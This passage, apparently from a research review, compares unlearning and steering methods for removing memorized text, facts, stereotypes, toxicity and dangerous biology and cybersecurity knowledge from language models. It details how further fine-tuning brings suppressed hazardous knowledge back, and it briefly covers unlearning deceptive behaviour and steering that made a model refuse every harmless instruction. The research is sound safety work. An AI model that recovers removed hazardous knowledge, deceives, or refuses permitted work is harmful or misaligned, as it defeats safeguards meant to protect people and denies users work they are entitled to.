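Applying the same removal method to different kinds of content can show whether they differ as targets. If one edit stops a model from reciting passages but leaves most facts in place, then passages and facts differ in some way that matters for removal, even if nobody knows where the model stores them. Several experiments allow this comparison, though most cover only two of the four targets, and some change the method along with the target.

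### An edit that keeps what many inputs share

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran the widest range of tests on their edit in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The edit removes the parts of the weights that few inputs depend on, and it needs no forget set. The researchers then measured how much of its memorized passages, facts, arithmetic and logic the model had lost. Their main model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public.

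The edit relies on *curvature*, a measure of how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A direction in weight space is sharp if a small step along it makes the predictions much worse, and flat if the step hardly changes them. Earlier research had linked memorized examples with sharp directions. A small change to the weights involved could stop a model from reciting the Velling post exactly, while many such changes would leave its grammar intact.

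Averaging over documents reverses this. The curvature for a whole dataset is the mean of the curvatures for its $N$ documents:

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}F_x.$$

Suppose the post appears once in a sample of a million documents. Along a direction that only the post uses, its curvature might be 1,000, which adds 0.001 to the average. Along a direction that every document uses for grammar, each document might have a curvature of 1, so the average is also 1. The post's direction is therefore a thousand times flatter than the grammar direction on average, even though it is a thousand times sharper for the post itself.

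Merullo and colleagues say that the directions of individual examples largely cancel out. "Dilution" would be more exact, because no document can contribute negative curvature to $F$. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) write in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that averaging shrinks whatever only one example uses by a factor of about the number of examples.

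Computing $F$ exactly is impossible for a large model. For a matrix of 4,000 by 10,000 weights, the full table of curvatures would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables for each weight matrix $W$:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],\qquad F_W\approx G\otimes A.$$

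Here $a$ is the activation entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient at its output. $A$ records which input patterns are common, and $G$ records which output patterns the loss is sensitive to. The researchers estimated both from about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text.

They then broke $W$ into components. Let $u_i$ be the main directions (eigenvectors) of $G$, with strengths $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ those of $A$, with strengths $\mu_j$. The matrix is exactly the sum

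$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j,$$

and the estimated curvature of each component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. A component ranks high if its input pattern is common in the text and its output pattern matters for the predictions.

The last step is to keep components from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if four components had curvatures of 50, 30, 15 and 5 and the chosen share was 60%, the edit would keep the first two. Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers.

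The ranking partly separates memorized text from other text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the bottom half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

### From recitation to logic

To measure recitation, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens of a passage from the training data and checked whether its next 48 tokens matched the passage exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last 8 tokens of famous historical quotations.

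| OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Balanced Subnet is an unlearning method that uses a forget set of memorized passages to learn which individual MLP weights to switch off. It suppressed new passages from the same collection but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed both because it does not target particular texts, so it cannot remove the Velling post alone. It also suppresses quotations that many users would want the model to keep.

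The last row of the table makes the role of curvature less clear. A singular-value edit ranks components by how much they contribute to the matrix itself, without using any data, and it did about as well as the curvature edit in this model. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the singular-value edit. The curvature edit still relies partly on labeled examples, since Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to decide which layers to edit. The 20% rise in perplexity is also considerable.

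Changing the prompts brought some of the text back. Huang and colleagues had shown that moving the boundaries of a prompt could undo earlier removal methods. When Merullo and colleagues moved the boundaries too, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. This was still well below the 35 tokens that Huang and colleagues measured after gradient ascent, though in a different model.

The edited model then took standard tests of other abilities. Scores are relative to those of the original model.

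| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The contrast between the two kinds of questions is the most informative. TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, is used both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. If an edited model does well with the page but poorly without it, the model can evidently still understand the question and find the answer in a text, so the edit damaged its ability to get the answer from its weights.

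Facts survived much better than passages, but the passage tests were also longer. An edited model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 3% of the 48-token passages but 80% of three-token answers. Length does not seem to explain the whole difference, because the quotations require only 8 tokens and their 16% completion rate corresponds to about 80% accuracy per token. At that accuracy, only about half of three-token answers would survive, fewer than the 74–86% in the table. This calculation is rough, but it supports a real difference between exact wording and facts.

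The edit affected some kinds of facts much more than others. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds, such as which city is a country's largest. Accuracy on the most common kinds changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. The researchers ranked the kinds of facts using results from an older OLMo model with different training data, and their measure tracks frequency only approximately. Still, the edit split facts roughly by how widely the training text used them. The name of Velling's employer would probably be among the facts most affected.

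The loss in arithmetic is harder to explain. In a problem about counting sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, including the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a harder academic test, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the sums, or that exact calculation may need weights that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, a component can be flat on average without holding anything memorized, and an edit aimed at memorized text will also remove a useful skill.

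Improved logic scores also need some caution. The paper's example of better reasoning uses the expression "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The edited model answered correctly and the original did not. But the edited model grouped the terms incorrectly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and these two mistakes happened to produce the right answer.

### What the edit might do to stereotypes and abuse

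Merullo and colleagues did not test the edit on stereotypes or toxicity. Their reasoning suggests that it would leave much of both in place, because it keeps directions that many inputs share. A model can use the link between nurses and women in many sentences, and in the experiments on DPO, small shifts in a very large number of neurons affected toxicity. Sondej and Yang expected their filter for facts to fail on tendencies for a similar reason.

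However, the results on facts suggest that this prediction should not cover every stereotype. If the model learned a stereotype about a rarely mentioned group from few documents, the edit might weaken it as much as it weakened the names of chief executives. The same could be true of abusive slang that is rare in filtered web text. The number of inputs that share a piece of content may predict the edit's effect better than whether the content is a fact, a stereotype or a style.

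Removing a memorized exception may also let a model fall back on the general pattern, as happened with an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. After the edit, it gave the memorized label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%.

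For images with wrong labels, this is an improvement. But suppose a language model has learned that a particular nurse is a man. If an edit removed this fact but kept the general association between nurses and women, the model might start calling him "she". Removing rare facts could therefore make stereotypes more visible without strengthening them. Nobody has tested this conjecture.

Bernstein and colleagues found that the result also depends on the layer and on the data used to estimate curvature. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training set of a small image classifier. In the first layer, keeping only about the top 45 directions gave nearly full accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff preserved accuracy on real images while removing it on the noise.

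The results were different for real images with wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues estimated curvature only from correctly labeled images, the edit separated the two groups in a late layer. The separation was weaker when the sample also included wrongly labeled images, which made up 10% of the training data. By the same logic, if a large share of the sample is abusive posts, the directions behind abuse might look like shared structure that the edit should keep.

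They also trained small transformers to infer a hidden numerical rule from examples in the prompt. After long training on a limited set of rules, the models memorized those rules and got worse at inferring new ones. Editing an MLP layer hurt performance on the memorized rules but recovered about half of the performance lost on new ones. Editing the attention layer in the same block hurt performance on both. Noise images, wrong labels and memorized rules each needed a somewhat different edit, although all count as memorization. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish the procedure from unlearning because the procedure cannot remove chosen examples.

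### Separate losses for dangerous knowledge and toxicity

Atil and colleagues started from the view that different targets need different training objectives, and built one for dangerous knowledge and one for toxicity. Both use the template $L=L_F+\alpha L_R$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain loss. Their starting point was RMU, whose two losses are

$$L_F=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M(t)-c\,u\rVert^2,\qquad L_R=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M(t)-M_0(t)\rVert^2.$$

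$M(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the model being trained, $M_0(t)$ is the activation in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies. The forget loss pushes the activations on dangerous text toward this random target and has no term for what the text means.

For dangerous knowledge, they changed the loss so that only the direction of the activation counts:

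$$L_F^{\text{knowledge}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\sum_{t\in x}\big(1-\cos(M(t),u)\big).$$

The retain loss changes in the same way and now compares the direction of $M(t)$ with that of $M_0(t)$. The forget loss in the paper still includes $c$, but a positive $c$ cancels out.

The toxicity loss replaces the random direction with directions that the researchers found by training probes:

$$L_F^{\text{toxicity}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{toxic}}}\sum_{i\in I}\big(M^i(x_{\text{last}})\cdot w^i\big)^2.$$

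$M^i(x_{\text{last}})$ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text in layer $i$, and $w^i$ is the toxicity direction for that layer. The loss is zero when the activation is perpendicular to this direction. Because of the square, the loss rises whether the activation moves toward the toxicity direction or toward its opposite, so training does not keep pushing the model toward the opposite of toxicity.

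The set $I$ contains nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of layers had toxicity directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a single direction would have been a poor target for the whole model. The earlier finding of nearly parallel toxic directions came from a few late-middle layers of GPT-2, and Atil and colleagues also found more similarity among late layers.

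As noted earlier, the probe loss lowered toxicity much more than the knowledge objective did. To take damage into account, the researchers multiplied an unlearning score by a score for retained knowledge:

$$S=\bar U\cdot\bar R,\qquad \bar R=\max\!\left(0,\frac{R-0.25}{0.75}\right).$$

$R$ is accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing gives 0.25. For toxicity, $\bar U$ is 1 minus the toxicity score. For dangerous knowledge, $\bar U$ measures how far accuracy on the hazardous questions has fallen toward the level of random guessing.

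| Combined score | Knowledge: original | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: own loss | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The 0.00 for Llama almost certainly means that the knowledge loss reduced the model's general knowledge to the level of guessing. A variant of RMU that adjusts $c$ during training also scored 0.00, on Mistral. So a loss designed for the right kind of content can still ruin a particular model. The probe loss had no such failure, but three of its four gains over the original model were only 0.02 or 0.03.

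On the toxicity score, where higher is better, RMU did slightly worse than no intervention in three models and the same in the fourth. The scores do not show why the probe loss did better, because the two methods differ in the direction they use, the number of layers and the tokens they act on. When Atil and colleagues applied the probe loss to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed near its original level in most cases, so the number of layers may explain much of the difference. Applying a random-direction loss to the nine layers used for the probe loss would have tested this. The comparison also lacks a test of a probe loss on dangerous knowledge.

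*Split, Unlearn, Merge* (Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses one framework for both toxicity and dangerous knowledge. The framework splits the forget set by some attribute, unlearns each part separately and merges the results. The attribute could be the group under attack for abusive text, or the scientific field for dangerous knowledge.

Atil and colleagues cite the work of Kadhe and colleagues as an example of treating both targets as the same problem. The two groups disagree less than that suggests, because Kadhe and colleagues' framework works with any unlearning method. A developer could train one copy of a model with a knowledge loss and another with a probe loss, then merge them. Splitting the data also allows for differences within one kind of content, which a single loss on the whole forget set would ignore.

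### Stereotypes that change as a side effect

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what happens if RMU's target vector represents a concept instead of being random. They kept dangerous biology and cybersecurity texts as the forget set, so stereotypes were not what the training was supposed to remove. With $h$ for the activation in the model being trained and $h_0$ for the original one, the main loss is

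$$L=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\lVert h(x)-(h_0(x)+c\,w)\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

A second version of the loss removes part of the original activation $h_0$ along a concept vector $w$, using the target $h_0-c\,(h_0\cdot w)\,w$. The vector comes from a probe that distinguishes stereotyped from anti-stereotyped answers to StereoSet items.

They then gave the models other StereoSet items as multiple-choice questions, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated answer. The last column leaves out the unrelated answers, so 50% means an even split between the other two.

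| Model and treatment | Stereotype | Anti-stereotype | Unrelated | Stereotypes among related answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 60.8% | 31.4% | 7.8% | 66% |
| Random vector added | 46.8% | 46.3% | 6.9% | 50% |
| Anti-stereotype vector added | 36.6% | 53.5% | 9.9% | 41% |
| Stereotype vector removed | 42.5% | 36.5% | 21.0% | 54% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 52.7% | 35.8% | 11.5% | 60% |
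| Random vector added | 53.0% | 36.7% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Anti-stereotype vector added | 47.7% | 40.2% | 12.1% | 54% |
| Stereotype vector removed | 45.6% | 37.6% | 16.8% | 55% |

Dang and colleagues count fewer stereotyped and more anti-stereotyped answers as less bias, so by their measure the anti-stereotype vector gave the best result in Mistral. If the goal is instead an even split between the two, that vector went too far, while the random vector, which had nothing to do with stereotypes, ended almost exactly at 50%.

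That casts doubt on using the random vector as a neutral comparison. Dang and colleagues prove that a random vector is very likely to be nearly perpendicular to any concept vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, their bound gives a chance of at most about 1.2% that the absolute cosine similarity exceeds 0.05. The random vector is therefore unlikely to have represented stereotypes, yet it changed the stereotype rate by 14 percentage points, so being nearly perpendicular to a concept vector evidently does not prevent side effects. On another test, which asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, training with a random vector made Mistral give neither answer to 93% of the positive reviews.

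The evidence for the concept vector is clearer in Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral. A random vector hardly changed its answers, while the anti-stereotype vector lowered the stereotype rate by 5 points. Removing the stereotype vector lowered the rate further, but it also led to more unrelated answers in both models, so part of the apparent improvement came from answers that no longer made sense.

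Training with the anti-stereotype vector also worked as unlearning. Mistral's accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 55.7% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 59.6% to 56.1%. The training therefore suppressed the dangerous knowledge fairly selectively, but it also shifted answers about social groups, even though those groups never appeared in the forget set. This fits the idea that stereotype scores measure a disposition, which can change even when the training text is about something else.

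Other dispositions changed even more. A vector for refusal raised the share of harmless instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 3.8% to 100%. The same procedure could also bring out facts. When the prompt contained only a country's name and the word "Label", Zephyr gave the capital 24.6% of the time. A vector for naming capitals raised this to 69.0%. The original model gave the capital 91.5% of the time when the prompt asked for it, so the vector mostly brought out facts already stored in the weights.

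Dang and colleagues also tried steering the original models with a truthfulness vector during inference. Answers became more truthful, but dangerous knowledge either stayed or declined together with general knowledge. Comparing this with the training version is a little unfair, because training used a forget set that specified which biology to suppress, and a truthfulness vector contains no such information. The researchers acknowledge that even the training may only mask the knowledge.

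### Steering traits and steering people

In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, first titled *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering more broadly, on 50 behaviors ranging from personality traits and deception to writing in capital letters and impersonating Marie Curie. For each behavior, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that encouraged it and on prompts that encouraged the opposite or neutral behavior. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15 as the steering vector, and added it at the same layer while the model answered new questions.

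GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. The baseline was the same model with a prompt that simply described the role.

| Behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of people, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's internal disposition but cannot supply knowledge. A steering vector for Marie Curie may change how the model writes without adding facts about her life. This would suggest using steering to remove toxic style and a different method to remove facts.

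Some results do not fit that division. Steering did much worse than prompting on types of people, such as pirates, even though a pirate is recognizable mainly by vocabulary, which is a matter of style. Steering could produce double spaces but often failed at writing in capitals. The score for a public figure combines manner of speech with biography, so a low score does not show which was missing.

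More importantly, the experiment added behaviors rather than removing them. A model has to recall many facts about Curie at the right moments to impersonate her, but disrupting one early step may be enough to stop it from talking about her, as the experiments on entity neurons suggest. Failing to make a model impersonate someone is therefore weak evidence about whether it can be stopped from talking about that person.

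Steering produced high scores for traits but lowered the quality of the answers. Across all behaviors, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received prompts instead. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. A steered answer could score high for a trait while ignoring the question. Bas and Novak also tested only one model and steered only one layer, which may have affected the categories differently, since facts about a person may depend on earlier layers than personality does.

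Steering a disposition is not always reliable either. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering moved a model's answers to a personality questionnaire steadily from one extreme to the other. But when the prompt also described an extroverted character, the answers followed that description, and steering had no visible effect at any strength. If the same is true of toxicity, a user could bring back a suppressed style by describing an abusive character. The questionnaire allowed only fixed answers, so the result may not hold for free writing.

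Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) did test free writing, using one steering method to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. It worked for all four, but strong steering caused repetition and factual errors. Prompting didn't degrade the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering, which was not the case in most of the categories that Bas and Novak tested. Combining the two gave the strongest control. Whether steering or prompting works better seems to depend on the task as well as the behavior.

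Style may also need more than one vector. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had models rewrite texts in the style of a particular author. They computed separate vectors for aspects such as tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. These vectors shared a common direction, but their remaining parts often conflicted, so averaging the vectors lost part of the style. In most comparisons, a method that combined them more carefully matched the target authors' style better than steering with a single vector. This agrees with the evidence that obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms have different directions, though one writer's style is not the same as a tendency to write abuse.

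### No single test of all four

No published experiment appears to have applied one removal method to passages, facts, stereotypes and toxic style in the same model.

| Study | Passages | Facts | Stereotypes | Toxic style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Atil and colleagues | No | Dangerous knowledge | No | Yes |
| Kadhe and colleagues | No | Dangerous knowledge | No | Yes |
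| Dang and colleagues | With *MUSE* | Dangerous knowledge, *MUSE* | As a side effect | No |
| Bas and Novak | No | Only through impersonation | No | Other traits, added |

Dang and colleagues come closest because they also ran their methods on the books and news articles in *MUSE*, but they used different models for *MUSE* than for the stereotype test. Tran and colleagues mention methods that steer several attributes at once, including toxicity, bias and truthfulness. Researchers could use such methods to compare stereotypes with toxic style in one model, but truthfulness is a general tendency and cannot substitute for a particular fact such as where Velling works.

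The easiest gap to fill is in the curvature experiment, because the code and the OLMo-2 models are public. Researchers could score the edited model on StereoSet and RealToxicityPrompts, using StereoSet's language modeling score to check whether any change in stereotypes only reflects a weaker preference for meaningful text over nonsense. They would also need a second edit that raises perplexity by the same 20% without selecting for curvature. If the curvature edit cut recitation to 3% but did not change stereotypes or toxicity, that would be good evidence that memorized passages can be removed separately from both. If toxicity fell equally under both edits, general damage would be the more likely cause.

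## Whether removed content stays removed

People often train open-weight models further, for example to make them follow instructions better. That training can bring back content that unlearning had kept out of the output, even if the new training text never mentions it. How easily the content returns is some of the best evidence on whether a method erased it or only suppressed it, but the measurement is easy to misread.

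### What a relearning test compares

In a relearning test, the return of the target after further training proves nothing by itself, because any model can learn where Dana Velling works from a text that mentions it. The test therefore needs a comparison model that never had the content and gets the same extra training. If $A_u(n)$ and $A_0(n)$ are the scores of the unlearned model and the comparison model after $n$ training steps, the unlearned model's head start is

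$$H(n)=A_u(n)-A_0(n).$$

After full erasure, the head start should stay near zero. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with a model trained only on the retain data. The retain-only model's score stayed low throughout, and the best unlearned model, which used a form of negative preference optimization, stayed close to it.

Large models rarely have such a comparison model, so testers often retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest, as Guo and colleagues did with the athletes. If training on other nurses' workplaces brings back Velling's, the answer cannot have come from that training text. This substitute works for facts that cannot be inferred from one another, but not for a tendency. A model trained on hundreds of insults aimed at other people would learn to insult Velling too, even if it had never insulted anyone before. Testing whether a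 tendency was removed therefore requires a comparison model that never had it.

A model can also match the comparison model's outputs and still relearn the removed content faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with models of 100 million parameters. One had learned English and Korean, and another only English. They trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's token probabilities on text in both languages until the models' outputs hardly differed. When both models then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model with random initial weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same for multiplication and division, so at least for skills like these, matching outputs do not prove that the skill was erased.

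In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) test for suppression without further training. They measure how much probability a model assigns to a forgotten subject's name early in its answer. One 8-billion-parameter model never named the subjects, but its score was six times their threshold for erasure. The test can therefore detect some suppression that is not apparent from the text of the answers. However, the formerly bilingual model would probably pass such a test, because its token probabilities were almost right.

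A small rise in a relearning test can also be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on dangerous knowledge. Some other unlearned versions regained little, but only because their general behavior had already collapsed. In other cases the relearning training is too weak to test durability, as in one setting of *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), where no model recovered anything and even the comparison model learned nothing from the forget set.

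### Retrieval changed, storage kept

An early explanation for why content returns came from Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. In two models of 7 billion parameters, they used two fine-tuning methods to unlearn ten well-known concepts per model. They then put parts of the original model back, five layers at a time, and computed

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}(\text{restored},\,\text{original})}{\text{MSE}(\text{unlearned},\,\text{original})}.$$

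MSE is the mean squared difference between two models' scores for the next token. A recovery of 1 means the model's outputs are the same as before unlearning.

Restoring the MLP value vectors had almost no effect, with recovery below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring attention outputs in the deeper layers gave a recovery of more than 0.4, and restoring neuron activations in the last two or three layers gave at least 0.8. Restoring both gave more than 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes how the model retrieves knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself in the value vectors. This agrees with the finding that toxic value vectors survive DPO.

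The experiment shows clearly that the value vectors still work after unlearning, because they produced nearly the original outputs when the original activations were restored. It is weaker evidence that the whole fact survived. The restored activations came from the model before unlearning, so they carried information about which value vectors to use. That information also depends on weights, namely the neurons' keys and everything before them. The conclusion that unlearning left the storage intact therefore depends partly on counting only the value vectors as storage.

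### Which changes last

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines which changes survive further training. The researchers recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and ranked directions in activation space by how much the activations varied along each. The highest-ranked directions, the *dominant components*, account for most of the variation and represent what many of the texts share. The lower-ranked *minor components* carry more of what is particular to individual texts.

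For each direction $v_k$, they compared the activations before unlearning ($h_o$), after it ($h_u$) and after further training ($h_r$):

$$R_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}.$$

A value of 1 means that further training completely reversed the change. Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components were harder to reverse. In a simplified linear model of training,

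$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant component is 90% restored, one with a hundredth of its variance is only about 2% restored.

Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. They tried this with RMU and with a loss that makes MLP outputs perpendicular to their original values. They also combined it with Sondej and Yang's filter, which removes common components from the weight update. The table shows accuracy on questions about the target facts, before and after training on other facts from the forget set.

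| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| Perpendicular loss | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With minor components only | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With the update filter | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With both | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

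RMU looked successful until the model was trained further. Targeting minor components helped only a little by itself, and most of the improvement came from the older filter. The choice of directions still mattered. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions, accuracy on cybersecurity was initially lower (19.9%) but rose to 37.6% after further training. A developer who compared the methods only before further training would have picked the less durable one.

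### RepSelect on knowledge and tendencies

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) ran the broadest test of durability, because it covered tendencies as well as facts. They targeted dangerous biology, dangerous cybersecurity and facts about famous people, along with two tendencies, sycophancy and a readiness to give harmful answers about animals. They tested three models, the largest with 15.7 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. For each method, they used the last version of the model whose predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text stayed within a fixed distance of the original's.

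Their explanation for why content returns resembles that of Xiao and colleagues. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest directions for the biology texts favored general words such as "virus", "outbreaks" and even "the". In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 34% of the measured weight change from further training on the forget set was in the top 50 directions. For existing unlearning methods the share was 33–41%, so the training that restores the content also reverses much of their weight change. For RepSelect it was only about 6%.

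RepSelect first trains a temporary adapter on the forget set so that the model shows the unwanted behavior clearly. With the adapter active, it computes the update that would make the forget set less likely and finds the update's 512 strongest directions $v_i$, with strengths $\lambda_i$. It then weakens each activation $a$ along them:

$$a' = a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i.$$

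The method shrinks a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 to a tenth of its size and leaves directions outside the 512 unchanged. It does the same on the gradient side, discards the adapter and changes the original weights in a single step.

On biology, only RepSelect removed much within the limit on side effects. The original Llama-3.1-8B gave the tokens of the correct answers an average probability of 16.0%. RepSelect lowered this to 2.0%, and it rose to 3.8% after further training. With the best of the five other methods, negative preference optimization, the probability was 13.7% before further training and 14.8% after. Even when Sondej and colleagues allowed thirty times as much drift, the probability stayed above 11% with all five.

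The results differed for harmful answers about animals, where some other methods initially did as well as RepSelect. The per-token probability of such answers was 15.6% in the original Llama, 12.4% after negative preference optimization and 12.8% after RepSelect. Further training completely reversed the other methods' effect. With RepSelect, the probability rose to 17.8%, above the original 15.6%, because this training also makes the original model more harmful. The probability was still about 13% lower than in the original model after the same training.

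Sondej and colleagues point out that reducing each token's probability by 13% cuts the probability of a 50-token answer to about 0.1% of its original value, since $0.87^{50}\approx 0.001$. But this applies to one exact answer, and a model could become much less likely to produce that wording while still giving equally cruel advice in other words.

The contrast between knowledge and tendencies is also hard to measure, because training on hundreds of harmful answers would probably teach a model to give them even if it had never done so. The researchers compared RepSelect with the original model, not with one that lacked the tendency, so nobody knows how much of the return was relearning and how much was new learning. The same doubt applies to *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026). One version of its unlearned model still gave deceptive answers only 2–3%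 of the time after training on ten examples, but 88% of the time after 25.

Still, the lasting effect on tendencies, though small, is larger than Sondej and Yang had expected from their earlier filter. Removing the temporary adapter eliminated 14–66% of the improvement for sycophancy, the animal answers and facts about famous people, but none of it for the two dangerous subjects. Sondej and colleagues explain that harmful tendencies are largely hidden by default, so training must bring them out before unlearning can target them. This explanation does not fit the facts about famous people well, since models usually produce such facts readily.

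### Why the facts returned and the wording did not

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) used ordinary instruction training as the further training, with no attempt to recover the removed content. The model was a Llama-2 7B that had memorized a collection of BBC articles. Klochkov's method keeps a second copy of the model that slowly follows the one in training, and penalizes differences between the two on general web text, which favors changes that hardly affect ordinary predictions. The forget loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient is largest for the tokens the model is most sure of.

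Klochkov then trained the unlearned model on a general set of instructions and answers, which is unlikely to contain the news articles. The first two rows are the *MUSE* scores for verbatim memorization and knowledge.

| Score | Original | Unlearned | After instruction training | Never saw the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| Facts in forgotten articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 33.1 |
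| Facts in retained articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | Not reported |

Instruction training undid about three quarters of the loss in facts but less than 5% of the loss in wording. Klochkov concludes that the knowledge had remained in the weights. A general improvement in answering questions may explain part of the recovery, since unlearning had also damaged that ability and the rise in MMLU shows that it came back. But the unlearned model still answered questions about the retained articles fairly well, so unlearning had evidently suppressed the forgotten facts in particular, and unrelated training undid most of that suppression.

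The format of the training data probably matters too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on text with sentence structure similar to the forgotten material restores more of it than training on text about the same topic. Instruction data consists of requests and answers, like the test of facts, while the test of wording has the model continue a news article. Training on unrelated news articles might have raised the verbatim score more.

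The verbatim score also started below 21.8, the score of a model that had never seen the articles, so the unlearned model was worse at continuing them than a model with only ordinary skill at writing news. One of Klochkov's example continuations switches to German mid-sentence. While the score is below that level, damage to the model's writing could hide passages that are still in the weights. The result shows that facts can return while the wording stays suppressed, but not that the method erased the wording.

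### Facts with many connections

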